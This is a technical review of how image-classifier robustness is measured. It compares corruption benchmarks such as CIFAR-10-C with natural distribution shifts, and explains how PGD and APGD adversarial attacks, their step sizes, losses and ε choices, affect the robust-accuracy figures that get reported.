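CIFAR-10-C-bar is a severe test because its corruptions were chosen to be very different from those in CIFAR-10-C. A corruption that turns up in use could be much closer to CIFAR-10-C, and a method would then probably keep more of its advantage, but it is hard to know in advance how close it will be. Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruption types to a test set. That test set has only 15 examples, and researchers have compared methods on the same 15 for years. Mintun and colleagues recommend a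 held-out set of dissimilar corruptions. The four validation types in CIFAR-10-C do not provide one because they resemble the test types.

### New photographs without artificial damage

Real images can also differ from the test set without any visible damage. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports tests of 30 classifiers on about 2,000 new photographs, now known as CIFAR-10.1, collected to match the original test set as closely as possible. The accuracy of common classifiers fell from about 93% to about 85%. But clean accuracy on the old images predicted accuracy on the new ones very well, and even small improvements often carried over.

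If better classifiers do better on every set of images, scores on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10.1 will tend to rise together even if robustness to noise or blur has no effect on accuracy on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1. This makes it harder to establish that a corruption score predicts accuracy on other images.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two. They tested 204 ImageNet networks and fitted a curve, β, that predicts a network's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on the ordinary one, using 78 networks without any special robustness method. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

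$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. According to the curve, one large network trained using 300 million extra images should have lost 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, a re-collected ImageNet test set. It lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

For each network outside the group of 78, Taori and colleagues computed effective robustness for average accuracy over 38 image corruptions and for accuracy on ImageNetV2. The two values had a correlation of 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Several networks had high effective robustness to corruptions but little or none on ImageNetV2. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped on new photographs, but it did not help every network.

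That result is strong evidence against using average corruption accuracy to predict accuracy on ordinary new photographs. It is weaker evidence about real fog or blur, because ImageNetV2 was not built around damaged photographs. There was also little effective robustness to predict, since the highest value Taori and colleagues list for accurate networks on sets of this kind is 2.1 points. They stress that the average predicting poorly does not rule out particular corruptions predicting well. Accuracy under brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked accuracy on the new photographs better than accuracy under most other corruptions did, although training on either gave no substantial effective robustness.

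The follow-up study by Laugros and colleagues seems to contradict this. Across 21 networks, they report a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy losses on ImageNet-C and on ImageNetV2. But they used the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting what clean accuracy predicts. They say the networks' clean accuracies were similar enough to compare the losses directly, but the networks range from ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt trained on extra data. Differences in general quality could therefore explain much of the correlation. Even with the plain loss, the correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings, was below 0.6.

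### Photographs with real blur

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argue in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) that gains on artificial corruptions can carry over to real ones. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 naturally blurred photographs in 100 classes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which describes the same photographs, reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on them. The lowest error came from combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network whose internal workings have been altered.

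This is direct evidence that artificial corruptions can stand in for real ones, but only for blur. Four of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C are blurs, so a real blurry photograph resembles images in the benchmark. The set also has only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points at 60% accuracy. That is enough to confirm large gains but not to rank similar methods.

The results on ImageNet-R go further, since paintings and toys do not look like noise or blur:

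| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| Pre-training on 10 times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

The combination cuts the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points without any gain on ordinary photographs, so better classification in general cannot explain the improvement. Taori and colleagues agree on this case, and give the combination an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Training on artificial changes can therefore help with natural ones, contrary to a strong version of their conclusion.

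But Hendrycks and colleagues also found shifts on which the same kind of training did little. When they trained networks on photographs of shop fronts in North America and tested them on shop fronts in France, error rates roughly doubled, and no augmentation method helped much. None of the methods they evaluated improved robustness consistently across all their tests.

Mintun and colleagues suggest an explanation consistent with both sides: gains carry over when a network represents the real change and the artificial one similarly, and probably do not otherwise. Blurry photographs resemble simulated blur, but French architecture resembles none of the 15 corruption types. They did not test this explanation on real images, but it is more useful than a general yes or no because someone with a few hundred photographs from the intended camera could measure the similarity.

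Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images. The smaller images have already lost most of their fine detail, so real blur may affect them differently.

### Networks pre-trained on web images

It is difficult to check whether the test corruptions were absent from a large pre-trained network's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pre-training on about a billion Instagram images could help on ImageNet-R, but they discounted the result because Instagram contains drawings and other renderings, while ImageNet excludes them. The same problem applies to CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, because its 400 million training images almost certainly include foggy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs. CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is still a valid measure of how well it classifies those corrupted images, but not of how well it handles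 corruptions absent from its training data.

Accuracy on familiar images is also not always enough to choose between pre-trained networks. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compared two published versions of each of 20 ImageNet architectures. The newer version always had the higher ImageNet accuracy, but the older version's features sometimes worked better for classifying new kinds of objects. Certain geometric properties of the features predicted these cases more reliably than accuracy did. This shows that the close link between accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10.1 depends on the classes staying the same. It doesn't show that corruption scores fail in the same way, because new classes are a different problem from corrupted images.

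### How little room is left at the top

In August 2025, two entries shared first place on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard, and none of the 23 entries was newer than 2022.

| Entry | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of pruned networks (2021) | 96.56% | 92.78% | 3.8 |
| NoisyMix (2022) | 96.73% | 92.78% | 4.0 |
| Adversarial augmentations (2021) | 94.93% | 92.17% | 2.8 |
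| AugMix, ResNeXt-29 (2020) | 95.83% | 89.09% | 6.7 |
| PRIME (2021) | 93.06% | 89.05% | 4.0 |
| Standard training | 94.78% | 73.46% | 21.3 |

Corruption lowers the standard network's accuracy by 21 points, but lowers that of the two leaders by only about 4. A new method can therefore beat them by at most about 4 points unless it also classifies clean images better. AugMix and PRIME have almost the same accuracy on corrupted images, but AugMix is nearly 3 points more accurate on clean images, so it loses more accuracy to corruption. Which of them is more robust depends on whether robustness is measured by accuracy on corrupted images or by the drop from clean accuracy.

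Random variation between training runs also matters more when there is so little room for improvement. Mintun and colleagues trained each method ten times, and the CIFAR-10-C results had a standard deviation of 0.6 points with ordinary training and 0.2 points with AugMix. If new methods vary as little as AugMix, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. A lead of 0.3 points over the current best could then easily arise by chance, but a gap as large as the 0.61 points between first and third place would be fairly unlikely to.

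An ensemble with a mean accuracy of 92.78% could still have a serious weakness on one corruption type. If it had its full clean accuracy of 96.56% on 14 types, its accuracy on the last would be only about 40%. Such an extreme case is unlikely, and readers can check for it because Croce and colleagues publish a file with RobustBench results for each corruption type and severity level.

Leaderboard scores are also weak evidence of accuracy on corruptions outside CIFAR-10-C. Seven entries are listed as using AugMix in training. One, a WideResNet-40-2, has 88.82% corruption accuracy, almost the same as the 88.9% that Mintun and colleagues measured with AugMix on that architecture. Their network's accuracy was 4.9 points lower on CIFAR-10-C-bar than on CIFAR-10-C. That drop is larger than the gap between the leaders' clean accuracy and their CIFAR-10-C accuracy. Testing the existing entries on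 a second set of corruptions would probably reveal larger differences than another improvement on CIFAR-10-C would.

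## How a PGD attack works, and how step size and iterations change its result

A PGD attack computes new test images for each network, whereas CIFAR-10-C uses the same images for all networks. A badly configured attack misses harmful perturbations and makes the network look more robust than it is. For a given norm and ε, the result depends on the step size, the number of iterations, the number of starting points and the loss.

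### From one step to many

PGD grew out of a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014. It computes the gradient at the original image and shifts every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

If the loss had the same slopes everywhere within the limit, no ℓ∞ attack could raise it more than a single full-size step does. In a real network, the slopes change as the image changes, so the right direction for a pixel at the start can be wrong a few units later. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio used an iterated form of the attack that takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues started the iterated attack from random points near the image.

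With ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps of 2/255 and 45.8% under 20 steps of the same size. One-step tests are even more misleading for networks trained on one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large ε gave no robustness to PGD, because the network had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. At small ε the loss is closer to linear, and according to *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, one-step training then works as well as multi-step training.

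### The algorithm

For a test image *x* with correct label *y*, PGD works as follows:

1. Classify the unmodified image. If the label is wrong, count an error and skip the attack. Otherwise, start either from the image itself or from the image plus a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the pixel values of the current image.
3. Take a step of size α. For ℓ∞, add α to each value with a positive slope and subtract α from each value with a negative slope. For ℓ2, divide *g* by its length and add α times the result.
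4. Project the image back into the allowed set. For ℓ∞, cut each value off at ε above or below the original value. For ℓ2, compute the length of the whole perturbation and, if it exceeds ε, multiply every change by ε divided by that length.
5. Clip every pixel value to the valid range, 0 to 255.
6. Classify the new image. If the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded and the image counts as an error.
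7. Otherwise return to step 2, until the iterations run out. The evaluator can then try again from another random start.

Writing Π for the projection and clipping together, the two updates are

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big)\;\;(\ell_\infty),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi\left(x_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right)\;\;(\ell_2)$$

Both updates discard the gradient's overall size, because it is a poor guide to how far the image should move. In the earlier example with slopes of 0.0002, adding 2 times the gradient would change each pixel value by only 0.0004, while the sign step changes it by 2. The sign step changes every pixel value by the same amount, while the ℓ2 step changes each one in proportion to its slope.

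Some programs test for success only after the last iteration. This can miss an earlier success, because a later step sometimes changes the image so that the network classifies it correctly again. Testing every intermediate image takes little extra computation, since the network already has to process each one to compute the next gradient.

### Two worked updates

In an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel with an original value of 100 can take any value from 92 to 108. If the random start is 105 and the slope is positive, the first step gives 107. If the slope is still positive, the second step gives 109, which the projection reduces to 108. Further upward steps leave the value at 108. If the slope then turns negative, the next step gives 106. The limit applies to the distance from the original value, not from the random start. For a pixel with an original value of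 252, the allowed range is only 244 to 255, because clipping removes anything higher.

Under ℓ2, the projection scales all values of the perturbation by the same factor. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the current perturbation is (0.3, 0.4). Its length is 0.5, equal to ε. The gradient divided by its length is (0.8, −0.6), and the step size α is 0.125. The step adds (0.1, −0.075) and gives (0.4, 0.325), whose length is about 0.515. The projection multiplies both values by 0.5/0.515, which gives about (0.388, 0.315). Once the perturbation's length reaches ε, the attack can change one pixel more only by changing others less.

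### Steps that are too small or too large

If α times the number of steps is less than ε, an attack that starts at the original image cannot reach the ε limit. Ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel value by at most 5/255, so an evaluator who runs this attack with ε = 8/255 is testing the network at 5/255. A random start puts some pixels closer to the values the attack moves them toward, but others farther away. A pixel that starts 8/255 below its original value has to travel 16/255, or 2ε, to end 8/255 above it.

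Very large steps cause a different problem, which is that the attack jumps between the corners of the allowed set and skips the values in between. With ε = 8 and α = 16, every pixel value with a nonzero slope moves to 92 or 108, wherever it was before. Suppose the loss is highest when the pixel value is 104. At 92 the slope is positive, so the attack moves to 108. There the slope is negative, so it moves back to 92. With α = 2 and a start at 105, the attack alternates between 105 and 103, each 1 away from the best value.

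Common rules for choosing α fall between these extremes. The table gives α under four of these rules and, in brackets, the farthest a pixel value can travel.

| Rule | ε = 8/255, 10 steps | ε = 8/255, 40 steps | ε = 2/255, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2/255 (2.5ε) | 2/255 (10ε) | 2/255 (10ε) |
| ε/4 | 2/255 (2.5ε) | 2/255 (10ε) | 0.5/255 (2.5ε) |
| ε/10 | 0.8/255 (1ε) | 0.8/255 (4ε) | 0.2/255 (1ε) |
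| 2.5ε divided by the number of steps | 2/255 (2.5ε) | 0.5/255 (2.5ε) | 0.5/255 (2.5ε) |

Three of the four rules give the same step size for ten steps at ε = 8/255, but different step sizes when ε or the number of steps changes. A fixed step of 2/255 is a quarter of the limit at ε = 8/255 and the whole limit at ε = 2/255. The ε/10 rule is meant for long attacks. With ten steps, an attack that starts at the image reaches the limit only if the slope never changes sign, and one that starts at a random point often cannot reach it.

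Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, used five steps of ε/3, a total of 1.67ε, so that the attack could reach the limit and still explore along it. They tested networks that sample an image unevenly, as the primate retina does. On images from ten ImageNet classes, these networks' advantage over the best ordinary one barely changed when the attack ran for 20 steps instead of five. A short attack can therefore be enough to compare two networks, even if it overstates the robust accuracy of both. This may not hold for other pairs, because one network may need a longer attack than the other.

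### What sweeps over the step size found

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried six step sizes for PGD: ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75. They attacked three CIFAR-10 networks (one with standard training, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one against ℓ2 attacks) and three for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. For each step size, they ran PGD for 150 iterations from ten random starts and kept the best run. The best step size on average was ε/10 for ℓ∞ attacks and ε/4 for ℓ2 attacks.

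A second comparison gave a different best step size for ℓ∞. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They ran each step size with and without momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. A step of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, while 2ε did best mainly on networks with masked gradients. Together, the two comparisons show that no fixed fraction of ε is best everywhere. Their results are compatible because they tested different networks and the first did not use momentum.

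The wrong step size can make a single network look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 that had no adversarial training, after rescaling its output scores to make its gradients usable. They measured 12.9% robust accuracy with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2, so following their average recommendation of ε/10 would have overstated this network's robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

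### More iterations and more starting points

Extra iterations extend the search from a given starting point, while extra starting points let the attack explore other parts of the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues varied both on an adversarially trained MNIST network, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and steps of 0.01. An image counts as an error if the attack succeeds from any of its starting points.

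| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty starts of 40 steps each lowered accuracy by 1.4 points more than a single run of 100 steps but required eight times as many gradient computations.

Mądry and colleagues reported that other PGD settings did not reduce their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy much below the 45.8% they measured with 20 steps. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The attacks ended at points about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does.

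An attack can reach many similar losses without finding the highest one. Even a slightly higher loss can change the prediction for an image close to the boundary between two classes. For the published version of the same CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured 44.75% accuracy with 100 iterations of their own variant of PGD, about one percentage point lower than the 20-step result. The conjecture therefore held up fairly well on this network.

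### The loss that the attack raises

PGD usually raises cross-entropy, but a higher cross-entropy does not always mean that the image is closer to a wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss measures that more directly. If *z* stands for the scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities, then

$$\mathrm{CW}=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$$

This is the highest wrong score minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Croce and Hein propose a third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the same quantity by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

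$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose a network with three classes gives the correct class a score of 5 and the others 3 and 1. Cross-entropy is 0.14, CW is −2 and DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the predicted label unchanged, but cross-entropy falls to about 0.000000002 and its gradient almost vanishes. CW becomes −20, while DLR stays at −0.5. An attack that uses DLR therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

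Averaged over the 43 networks, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 gave a robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with CW and 50.5% with DLR. Cross-entropy was therefore the weakest of the three losses on average, but results for individual networks are more mixed. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein's variant of PGD found slightly more errors with cross-entropy (44.8% robust accuracy) than with DLR (46.0%), even though the DLR attack had five starts and the cross-entropy attack had one.

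The choice of loss can also change how two networks compare. Croce and Hein tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. Their robust accuracies were 57.0% and 57.1% when the attack used cross-entropy loss, but 55.7% and 44.6% when it used DLR loss. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have rated the networks about equally robust and overestimated the second network's robust accuracy by at least 10 points.

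An attack can also aim for a particular wrong label. Croce and Hein's targeted DLR attack tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn. On all 24 CIFAR-10 networks they tested this way at ε = 8/255, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 12.5 percentage points more than untargeted DLR with five random starts. Nine targets need almost twice as many iterations as five starts, so the extra searching could account for a little of the improvement.

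### How APGD adjusts its own step size

In these tests, Croce and Hein used Auto-PGD (APGD), a variant of PGD that is part of AutoAttack. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed set, and reduces them when progress slows.

Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step, from the current image *x*ₜ to a point *z*. It then combines 75% of that step with 25% of the previous move:

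$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+0.75\,(z-x_t)+0.25\,(x_t-x_{t-1})\big)$$

At certain checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 iterations, Croce and Hein's formula puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With ε = 8/255, the step is 16/255 for the first 22 iterations. APGD then halves the step to 8/255 if only 12 of those 22 steps raised the loss, but keeps it at 16/255 if at least 17 did. The checkpoints get closer together because the attack explores widely at first and then refines the best image.

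The condition about the highest loss detects attacks that cycle without making progress. Suppose the loss repeatedly rises from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and then falls back to 1.0. Exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, so the rule about successful steps would never reduce the step size.

With the same number of iterations, APGD found more errors than the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. Its average advantage over the strongest single version, momentum with ε/4, was 0.8 to 1.9 points. On average, the automatic step size mattered less than switching from cross-entropy to one of the other losses. Its main benefit is that evaluators no longer have to tune α for every network or rely on someone else's tuning.

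### Checking whether the attack has finished

An evaluator can plot the share of images still classified correctly after each iteration. If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, more iterations would probably lower it further. If it has levelled off, the evaluator can repeat the attack with several larger and smaller step sizes. Croce and Hein found that the loss under fixed-step PGD levels off after a few iterations at almost any step size, often below what APGD reaches, and they conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. A flat accuracy curve may therefore mean only that the attack can make no more progress at that step size.

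For APGD, the evaluator needs a separate run for each number of iterations. A run planned for 1,000 iterations keeps its large steps for the first 220, so its loss rises more slowly than in a run planned for 100, although it reaches a higher final loss. Using the accuracy at iteration 100 of the long run would therefore make a 100-iteration attack look weaker than it is. Fixed-step PGD under the 2.5ε rule also needs separate runs, because α changes with the planned number of steps.

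Running PGD from more random starts is another useful check, but agreement between the starts can be misleading. Croce and Hein attacked an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 images, using PGD with cross-entropy loss, 150 iterations and a step size of ε/10. They compared PGD with their FAB attack, which has no step size and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

| ε | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 1 start |
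|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 49.8% | 49.3% | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| 8/255 | 30.5% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 23.8% |
| 10/255 | 25.8% | 23.7% | 22.4% | 15.4% |

At ε = 4/255, PGD and FAB agree. At 8/255, a single FAB run finds errors on almost 6 percentage points more of the images than PGD, even though 99 extra random starts lower PGD's result by only 0.9 points. A small change from extra starts therefore doesn't show that PGD has found nearly all the errors. All the PGD runs use the same loss and step size, so they can miss the same errors. Running 100 random starts at five values of ε took almost nine hours for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

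APGD's success rate can also level off too early. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, combined APGD's step-size rule with a search that uses earlier gradients to choose more varied directions. On an example network, APGD's success rate rose quickly and then almost stopped rising, while the new attack kept finding errors until the end of the run. The new attack had a higher success rate than APGD on 63 of 64 networks.

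The differences were small, however. With five starts each on 17 CIFAR-100 networks, the new attack ranged from 0.2 points worse to 1.0 points better than APGD. Going from one start to five improved APGD by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Even so, a half-point difference between two networks could disappear under a better search.

Accuracy under any PGD setting is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lowest accuracy found across many settings is the closest estimate. Reporting it is therefore not cherry-picking, unlike reporting only the most favourable corruption type. A comparison between two networks becomes unfair, however, if the evaluator searches harder on one of them, for example by tuning the step size only for the competing method.

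### Loss curves and the step at which an image fails

PGD also produces a record of how the loss, gradients and predicted label change during the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether this record can be used to tell how robust a network is. He trained three small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28 by 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. One had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training with ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD with 20 steps of ε/4 and three random starts.

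| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For each network, Durgule then recorded a single PGD run on 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly. At ε = 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, which ended at mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracy differed by almost 60 points, so Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish robust networks from weaker ones.

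But that gap is at ε = 0.2, while the loss curves are from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. One would expect similar curves from networks that are about equally robust at that limit. The experiment shows that a loss curve at one ε is weak evidence of accuracy at a larger ε, but not that loss curves miss large differences at the same ε.

Two networks can have the same mean loss after a PGD attack but misclassify different numbers of images. Suppose every image ends with a loss of 0.6 on one network. The correct class then has a probability of about 55%, so the network classifies every image correctly. On another network, 90% of the images end with a loss of 0.1 and 10% with a loss of 5.1. The mean is also 0.6, but the network misclassifies the images in the second group, so its robust accuracy is 90%.

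Durgule also measured how closely the gradient's direction matched from one step to the next, on a scale from −1 to 1. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The network with less consistent gradients was more robust, so consistent gradients are not a sign of robustness. Inconsistent gradients could also mean that it is harder for the attack to find changes that increase the network's error, which would be a reason to run it for more steps or with smaller ones.

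According to Durgule, the clearest signal was the first step at which each image was misclassified. On the network with standard training, most images failed at the first update. Failures were spread across steps on the network trained at ε = 0.1, and many images survived the whole attack on the network trained at ε = 0.2. However, the accuracies in the table imply that about 85% of correctly classified images survive on the network trained at ε = 0.1, and 89% on the one trained at ε = 0.2. Robust accuracy already includes these survivors, so the step of first failure only adds information about when the other images failed.

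That timing is most useful for checking the attack. If most failures come early and almost none in the last few steps, running this attack longer will probably change little. If images are still failing at step 20, the reported robust accuracy is too high. Step numbers are comparable only when α and ε are the same. For example, an image that fails once its pixel values have moved steadily by 6/255 takes three steps at α = 2/255 but 12 at α = 0.5/255, even though the network is equally robust in both cases.

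## Choosing ε, and why ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results are not interchangeable

Even a well-tuned attack measures robustness only in the norm and at the ε the evaluator chose. For CIFAR-10, the usual limits are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, both for pixel values between 0 and 1. Such limits are conventions rather than measurements of what people can see, and they differ between data sets. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and later researchers kept that number. Their MNIST network used 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, almost ten times as large, while the ImageNet comparison in *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 4/255.

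Using the same limit makes results easier to compare. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compares a fast form of adversarial training with published results at 8/255 without rerunning the competing methods. The ℓ2 limit has varied more. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* uses 0.5, while *MMA Training* (2018) includes networks trained at five limits from 0.5 to 2.5.

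### What each limit allows

The table compares what an attacker can do within each limit. Its first three rows use the 0 to 255 scale.

| | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a single value | 8 | about 128 |
| Largest equal change to all 3,072 values | 8 | about 2.3 |
| How many values can change by 8 | 3,072 | 254 |
| Largest ℓ2 length | about 1.74 | 0.5 |

Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.5 / 55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Applied to a single value, a perturbation of the same length changes it by half the pixel range, enough to turn a dark red value into a bright one.

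Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so neither test is simply the harder one. If *R*∞(ε) and *R*₂(ε) stand for a network's true robust accuracy in the two norms, the geometry guarantees only that

$$R_2(\varepsilon\sqrt{3072})\;\le\;R_\infty(\varepsilon)\;\le\;R_2(\varepsilon)$$

At ε = 8/255, the formula puts ℓ∞ accuracy between the ℓ2 accuracies at radii 1.74 and 0.031. That range is too wide to convert a published score in one norm into a score in the other. The left half of the formula also shows that accuracy at the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is a lower bound on ℓ∞ accuracy, but only for ℓ∞ limits up to 2.3/255.

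Both limits are small compared with the changes that CIFAR-10-C corruptions make to an image. The mildest Gaussian noise typically moves an image by an ℓ2 distance of 2.2, farther than any ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can. PGD does more harm with a smaller change because it uses the model's gradients to find a direction that increases the loss.

### Mistakes of scale

Many programs subtract a mean from the pixel values and divide by a standard deviation before the images reach the network. For CIFAR-10, that standard deviation is about 0.247 on the 0 to 1 scale. If an evaluator applies ε = 8/255 to the rescaled images, the original values change by at most 8/255 × 0.247, or about 2/255. To allow changes of up to 8/255 in the original values, the limit on the rescaled images would have to be (8/255) / 0.247 ≈ 0.127.

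Making the rescaling the first layer of the network is safer, because the attack then works on ordinary 0 to 1 images. The evaluator can also save the attacked images and find the largest change to any value. That change should be 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, because a successful ℓ∞ attack nearly always pushes some values to the limit.

Other scales cause the same confusion. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) scales CIFAR-10 images to between −1 and 1 and gives ε as 8/256. If that ε applies to the scaled images, each pixel value can change by about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. If it applies to images scaled to between 0 and 1, the limit is about 8.

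Rounding has a smaller effect. Some researchers write 0.031 in place of 8/255, which lowers the limit to 7.9/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) treats the two as equal in its default settings. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses 0.03, or 7.65/255.

In April 2026, RobustBench marked seven of its 99 ℓ∞ entries as using ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255. One of them, ranked 63rd, has an accuracy of 88.70% on clean images and 53.57% under attack, an average loss of about 4.4 points for each 1/255 of ε. At that rate, rounding 8/255 to 0.031 adds about 0.4 points to a score, and rounding it to 0.03 adds about 1.5. Two unmarked entries just below it score 53.51% and 53.42%, so the difference in ε alone could explain why they rank lower.

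### A curve instead of a single point

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) attacked three CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ2 limits, using the first 500 test images. One network had standard training, one had adversarial training in ℓ2 with ε = 80/255 (about 0.31), and one had adversarial training in ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255. The first three result columns give the lowest accuracy under any of six attacks. The last column gives the accuracy under PGD alone, with 10,000 random starts per image.

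| ℓ2 limit ε | Standard | ℓ2-trained | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained, PGD only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 81.2% |
| 0.1 | 67.6% | – | – | – |
| 0.15 | 53.6% | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 42.2% | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | – | 65.6% | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 9.2% | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | – | 47.8% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| 0.75 | – | 32.4% | 33.2% | 36.2% |
| 1.0 | – | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
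| 1.25 | – | 11.4% | 12.0% | 30.2% |

Each column shows how robust accuracy changes with ε. The standard network starts 8 points above the ℓ2-trained one but is below it at ε = 0.15. The ℓ2-trained network must still have at least 65.6% there, because increasing ε can never raise true robust accuracy. Straight lines between the measured points would cross near ε = 0.05.

The curves cross because a network can label more clean images correctly and still have errors much closer to them. A curve's height at ε = 0 is the network's clean accuracy, and its steepness depends on how far the images lie from the nearest error. In the table, the standard network misclassifies half the test images once ε reaches about 0.17, compared with about 0.47 for the ℓ2-trained network.

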